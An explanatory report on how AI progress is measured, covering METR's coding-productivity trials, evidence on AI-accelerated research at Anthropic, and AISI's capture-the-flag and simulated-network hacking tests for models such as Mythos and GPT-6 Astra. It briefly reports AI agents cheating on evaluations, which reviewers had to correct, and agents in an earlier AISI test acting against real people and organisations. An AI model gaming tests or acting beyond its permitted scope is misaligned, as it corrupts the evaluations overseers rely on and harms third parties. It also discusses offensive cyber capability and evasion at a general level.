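METR tried to measure this in early 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

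Developers in one study took 19% longer when they used AI, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a follow-up study in which newer models made developers materially faster, so the slowdown finding is out of date. The finding about perception matters more now, because laboratories still use their employees' impressions as evidence.

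The follow-up also showed that this kind of trial was becoming hard to run. METR paid $50 an hour, but more developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. In February 2026, METR reported that 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so METR thinks its estimate probably understates how much AI helps. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

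Two other studies from 2026 looked at output in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is good evidence that the developers were not simply submitting more broken code. But pull requests vary in size, and developers told to double their output have a reason to split their work into smaller ones. A low revert rate is also weak evidence that the new features were worth building.

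Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so most of the extra code had not turned into extra products that people wanted.

Part of the reason is that programmers do much more than write code. They also decide what to build, talk to colleagues, review changes and wait for results. Suppose coding takes up a share *p* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Total output then rises by a factor of

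1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding is half of the job and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, total output rises by only 47%. If coding becomes eight times as fast, output rises by 78%. Even with infinitely fast coding, the other half of the job still takes as long as before, so output can at most double.

### Two programs built by agents

Companies sometimes answer doubts about benchmarks by having agents build a complete program. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described one such project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run. Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines for about $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and it passed 99% of a demanding set of compiler tests.

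Carlini acknowledged that the agents' compiler needed GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC makes with all its optimisations switched off. He wrote none of the compiler but put a lot of work into the tests and tools the agents used to check their progress.

Anthropic published the code, so anyone could try it. One of the first users reported that the compiler could not build "Hello, world", the traditional beginner's program, because it failed to find some standard files on that user's computer. The fault is minor compared with the achievement of building Linux, but a developer's own tests tend to miss faults of this kind.

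In January 2026 Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's trial, announced that its agents had worked for almost a week and written more than a million lines of code for a new web browser. Programmers who downloaded the code could not run the browser because the code did not compile. After Cursor repaired it, Simon Willison ran the browser and found that it displayed web pages legibly, though with obvious faults. It also relied on existing open-source components for some basic work, which weakened Cursor's claim that it was built from scratch.

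Both projects were real achievements for early 2026, and today's models are much stronger. The compiler is the better evidence, because Carlini described its failures as well as its successes and the program mostly did what Anthropic said. But building a C compiler was an unusually favourable task, and few commercial projects begin with such a clear definition of success. C has a detailed written standard, large collections of tests already exist, and the agents could compare their results with those of a working compiler.

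### How much code AI writes at the laboratories

Laboratories also cite their own software development as evidence. Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude was responsible for a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Such shares measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how much faster the work went. If an engineer spends an hour instructing an agent and checking its work on a change that would have taken an hour to write by hand, the agent has written all of the code but saved no time.

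Output per person is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued from this figure that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers.

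This seems to contradict the limit calculated above because that limit assumes that each piece of research always needs the same mix of code and other work. If that were true, and coding was half of a researcher's job, even infinitely fast coding would only free up that half of the week for other work. Researchers could then do twice as much of everything, including code, but not eight times as much code. Kwa concluded that they must be using more code for each piece of research. They might, for example, run several experiments instead of spending a long time choosing the best one.

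Kwa therefore used a standard economic model in which extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. In its simplest version, with coding at half of the job, research output is proportional to

√(code × other work).

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research output.

The answer could depend on how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily stand in for the other. Kwa's equations give the following results for an eightfold rise in code:

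| Elasticity of substitution | Required speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and move their time to other tasks, so only a very large speed-up could explain the eightfold rise. When it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, most closely when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which explains the title of Kwa's note.

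The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI. Models often write longer code than people. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. With Kwa's rough central figure of 1.8, the eightfold rise shrinks to a little over fourfold, and the simple model estimates that research output is about 2.1 times as high. People also use agents to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

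Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought these problems could invalidate the argument. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The simple model then gives about 1.6. Rush agreed that a doubling was plausible but objected to inferring so much from a single metric.

Kwa replied to the point about length by looking at when the increase happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, so longer code is unlikely to account for most of the later growth. Kwa's central estimate remained about 2.5 times, though Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and acknowledges that others at METR disagree. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how its researchers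 divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

Even if Kwa is right, research as a whole would speed up by less than researchers' productivity rises, because it also depends on computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research has suggested that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

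### What employees believe

Staff surveys give the largest estimates of productivity gains. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a thread by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted on LessWrong by wunan. Wijk suspected these figures were inflated. For a later model, Claude Mythos, Anthropic cited a gain of about 4x.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the second figure, taken literally, would mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

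By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People had answered with little thought, and a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Under Greenblatt's rule, if employees really were 12 times as productive, research would be almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate of the company's acceleration.

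Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. METR had expected this difference, since people can speed up work that matters little. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution about self-reported gains.

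Surveys can also make models look less capable than they are. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, and reported that none of them thought it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found serious problems with this evidence. The most sceptical answer employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A 40% chance of automating the job would be alarming, but an employee who believed that was the chance would have had to pick the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

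Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and it labelled the key table as a list of abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied a higher chance, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR had no particular reason to think the company had pressed them to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no".

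Anthropic's survey could not support its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but the conclusion was sound. METR agreed with it based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A laboratory's main product is its next model, so if AI makes its researchers more productive, its models should improve faster. This can be checked without asking researchers how productive they feel.

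METR spent 11 weeks on such a check at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It studied test scores for released and unreleased models and data on staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

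The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October contribute a lot to this result. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Outsiders therefore could not have established the acceleration from the models they could use.

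METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's models to improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, then without that help Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet do much research entirely by itself.

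Lorica reports that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like a speed-up.

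All the weaknesses of benchmarks apply here too. A constant flaw would not make the line steeper, but a growing effort to train models on tasks like those in the index could. METR's estimate therefore supports Anthropic's claim that AI is speeding up its research, but it does not show that the models' usefulness in ordinary software work has grown twice as fast.

Readers also have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic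 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers did not all agree on how to read the evidence. But Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations produced the finding.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic intends to guard its models better against theft and to monitor its research more closely by then. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

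A confidential version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the report's main indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was true of that number, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

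METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

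## How hacking ability is tested: exercises and simulated networks

An attack on a computer is easier to grade than a change to a software project, because the attacker either reaches the target or does not. Building a realistic target is the hard part. Much of the detailed evidence from outside the laboratories comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, sometimes before their release. AISI uses short exercises that each test one skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a whole attack.

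### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a string of characters, called the flag, behind a weakness in a system. The agent passes if it finds and submits the flag. The grader only has to compare two strings, so these tasks avoid most disputes about what counts as a correct answer. But the grader can't tell from the flag how the agent got it, and AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

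The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of difficulty, based on the experience a person would typically need. The counts below are for the 70 tasks, out of 96, that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

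| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Models had five attempts at each task in the top two tiers, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

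OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores on expert tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview therefore has two scores, 73% and 68.6%. The second is for expert tasks in an "advanced suite", so AISI may have changed the set of tasks, or it may have run the model again. Either way, the difference is too small to matter. All four later percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Each score would have a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, so nobody can tell from them which model is better. Both did clearly better than Opus 4.7, which would have succeeded 51 times.

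### Two simulated networks

A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can sustain an attack that long. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to survey it, then work up to complete control of it. AISI's experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain of 32 steps, so they can record how far each attempt gets. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the chain. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

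"Cooling Tower" simulates a network with industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it as a seven-step attack. Part of the attack goes through ordinary office IT. Mythos Preview did not complete the range in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the IT part, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

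On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack. According to Digital Watch, AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, but AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 in 10. AISI does not explain the change in the later post. It may have repeated some runs or counted one differently.

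That post also gives results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and AISI had reported only weeks earlier that Mythos Preview could not.

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, which completed the range once in ten attempts. They reported that the most capable closed models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and that the leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. They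 did not name the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 are the likely candidates.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

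(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the other results gives the following ranges:

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
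| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 are practically the same. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten, but that difference could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

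Larger gaps are more informative. Kimi K3 succeeded once and the best closed model seven times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The average number of steps completed also helps, because it shows how far failed attempts got. Opus 4.6 never completed the range, but it got halfway on average.

### How the budget changes the result

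Older models got stuck early, so a larger token budget rarely helped them much. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models from late 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field's usual limits. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had rerun some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each letting the agent act and see the result. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

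AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. At the same pace, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. A test with a low token cap can therefore badly understate a model's ability, but fully measuring performance on the hardest tasks soon becomes expensive.

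At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with a valuable target could easily spend more, so a model's failure on a small budget is poor evidence that it is safe. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If an attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283.

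A low token cap can completely hide a model's ability to carry out long attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have given every model a completion rate of zero. On Cooling Tower, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million, according to Doroshenko's figures. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed low cap understates progress as well as ability.

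Short time limits weaken some of laboratories' reassuring published results. Meta justified its 15-minute limit by noting that successful runs ended early, but the easiest successes come first, and AISI's agents often solved hard tasks only after working much longer. Meta's model may have been too weak to benefit from more time, but only a longer test could have confirmed that.

### Attacks without defenders

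A model with a true success rate of 11% would have a 69% chance of completing The Last Ones at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, and the attacker could lose access.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no security team or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm on a defended network. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to gain. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's result in April only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

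AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) presented results from a harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes protections including separate domains for the office, management and research systems, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software that automatically detects and blocks attacks on each machine. The agents had to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems without login details or hints from AISI.

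In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models on The Last Ones, never succeeded. Even with so few runs, these results imply that both Astra models have true success rates of at least about 75% under the same conditions.

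The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The newer model's median token use was 73.1 million, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In this case the outside testers, like most forecasters, underestimated what the models could do.

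Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be at a well-run company:

- A setup error gave the agents access to internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, so the test began from a partly successful break-in.
- No person or AI system responded to what the endpoint protection detected.
- AISI had switched off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation.
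- The network had no real users and no cloud services, on which most companies now rely.

AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. It ran the tests without internet access. After an incident in July, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its earlier tests had acted against real people and organisations.

AISI treats the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. But the models would probably succeed less often against a company whose security team is watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He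 also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

### Tests on real systems

In June 2026, Irregular's *FrontierCyber* described a benchmark built from real devices and software, such as phones, routers and databases, which keep their normal defences where possible. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and does not suggest where to look. It sets the starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a flag that only a successful attack can reach. Many tasks require a model to find a previously unknown vulnerability, so memorised answers are much less of a problem.

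Nobody knows in advance how hard such a task is, or whether it has a solution, so Irregular estimates the difficulty and revises its estimate after seeing how the models perform. It also gives credit for partial progress. For example, it might install an app with a unique name on a phone and ask the agent to attack the phone through its browser. If the app's name then appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has almost certainly seen information the browser should have hidden.

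The benchmark's difficulty changes over time because manufacturers keep fixing their software and researchers keep publishing new flaws. Irregular warns that results from June and September are not comparable, even on the same version of the benchmark. A fair comparison of two models requires testing them at the same time.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time, though AISI also calls that network hardened. Both findings can be true because "hardened" is not a standard measure. A company network has many machines, and there are many possible mistakes in how they are set up to work together. Zero Energy had a setup error that helped the attacker. A fully updated phone or browser has far fewer openings,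 and its maker has usually spent years closing them.

In Irregular's separate tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion is the skill that matters most against a watchful defender, and the tests without defenders do not measure it.

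FrontierCyber does not yet fill this gap either, since Irregular mentions tasks in which the agent must avoid triggering alerts only as a possible addition. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) does include live opponents, in contests where each agent must protect its own systems while attacking others. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company has an interest in this result because it develops such tools, and the outcome seems to depend heavily on the network, given the wide range. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the 100% on Zero Energy would hold against an active defence.

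Security practitioners have made the same complaint. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said in the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that Armadin's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He considered the field very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His comments came several months before Zero Energy, which is a clear step forward but still lacks the people who would respond to an attack.

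### Laboratories' scores and outside scores

According to Doroshenko, OpenAI reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 on its own professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. AISI gave the same model 71.4% on expert tasks. OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, whereas AISI averaged over all attempts. If the attempts at each task were independent, OpenAI's score could correspond to an average single-attempt success rate of anywhere from 24% to 96.3%, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. AISI's figure falls within that range, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's.

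ExploitBench allows a closer comparison because OpenAI, AISI and CAISI have all used it. Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the leading US models averaged 76.2% in the joint AISI and CAISI evaluation, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The average covers several unnamed models, but it suggests OpenAI's figure was about right.

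The benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash, as well as for a complete exploit that runs the attacker's own code. In the outside evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing a single exploit, and the leading models completed an average of 20 out of 41 exploits, or 49%, according to CAISI. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5% is therefore probably much higher than the share of vulnerabilities it could fully exploit.

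The closest outside check on OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra is AISI's testing on Zero Energy, a simulated network without a security team. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra completed every uninterrupted one, which supports OpenAI's description of the model as a large advance in hacking. But OpenAI also declared that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold, which concerns well-defended real systems, and results on Zero Energy cannot establish that. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which is a reason for caution. This doesn't disprove the exploits that OpenAI published, but it suggests that Astra's success depends a great deal on the target.

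### How soon open-weight models catch up

The safeguards on a closed model protect the public only while attackers have no equally capable alternative. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. AISI therefore measures how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed models.

AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the ranges, it performed like Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may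 be slightly shorter.

Open models can also be much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Kimi K3 fits the same pattern. In July it reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Yet CAISI described it as significantly below the best models, which averaged 28.5 steps by then. Both comparisons are accurate, because the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the leading models are improving faster.

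Help Net Security reports that the NCSC estimates open models lag closed ones by four to six months, and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, which would mean open models match Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. However, the open models AISI used to measure the lag had only caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains it had recorded. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat those gains as quickly.

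## Measuring ability by the length of the task

The tests described so far use units that don't convert into one another, such as issues resolved, flags found and steps completed on a network. Each test also stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly all of it. In March 2025 METR proposed a common unit, the time a task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. These horizons have risen exponentially, and people often cite METR's chart of them as evidence of how fast AI is improving.

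### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
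3. It picks a scaffold for the model on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set.
4. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores. Their decisions can matter so much that METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

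The curve is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. It starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, the chance depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. A task twice as long as the horizon has the same predicted chance whether the horizon is one hour or ten.

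METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours. The formula reaches 80% when β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. Sixteen hours is two doublings of four hours, so β is about 1.39 ÷ 2, or 0.69. With these values, the curve predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

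### What the number does not mean

A 16-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A 50% time horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model can do half of all jobs that take a person 16 hours. METR's tasks have clear goals, and the people it timed had never seen the projects before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

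Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Even within METR's own tasks, a model with a 50% success rate at a given task length rarely has an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

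### New tasks, new estimates

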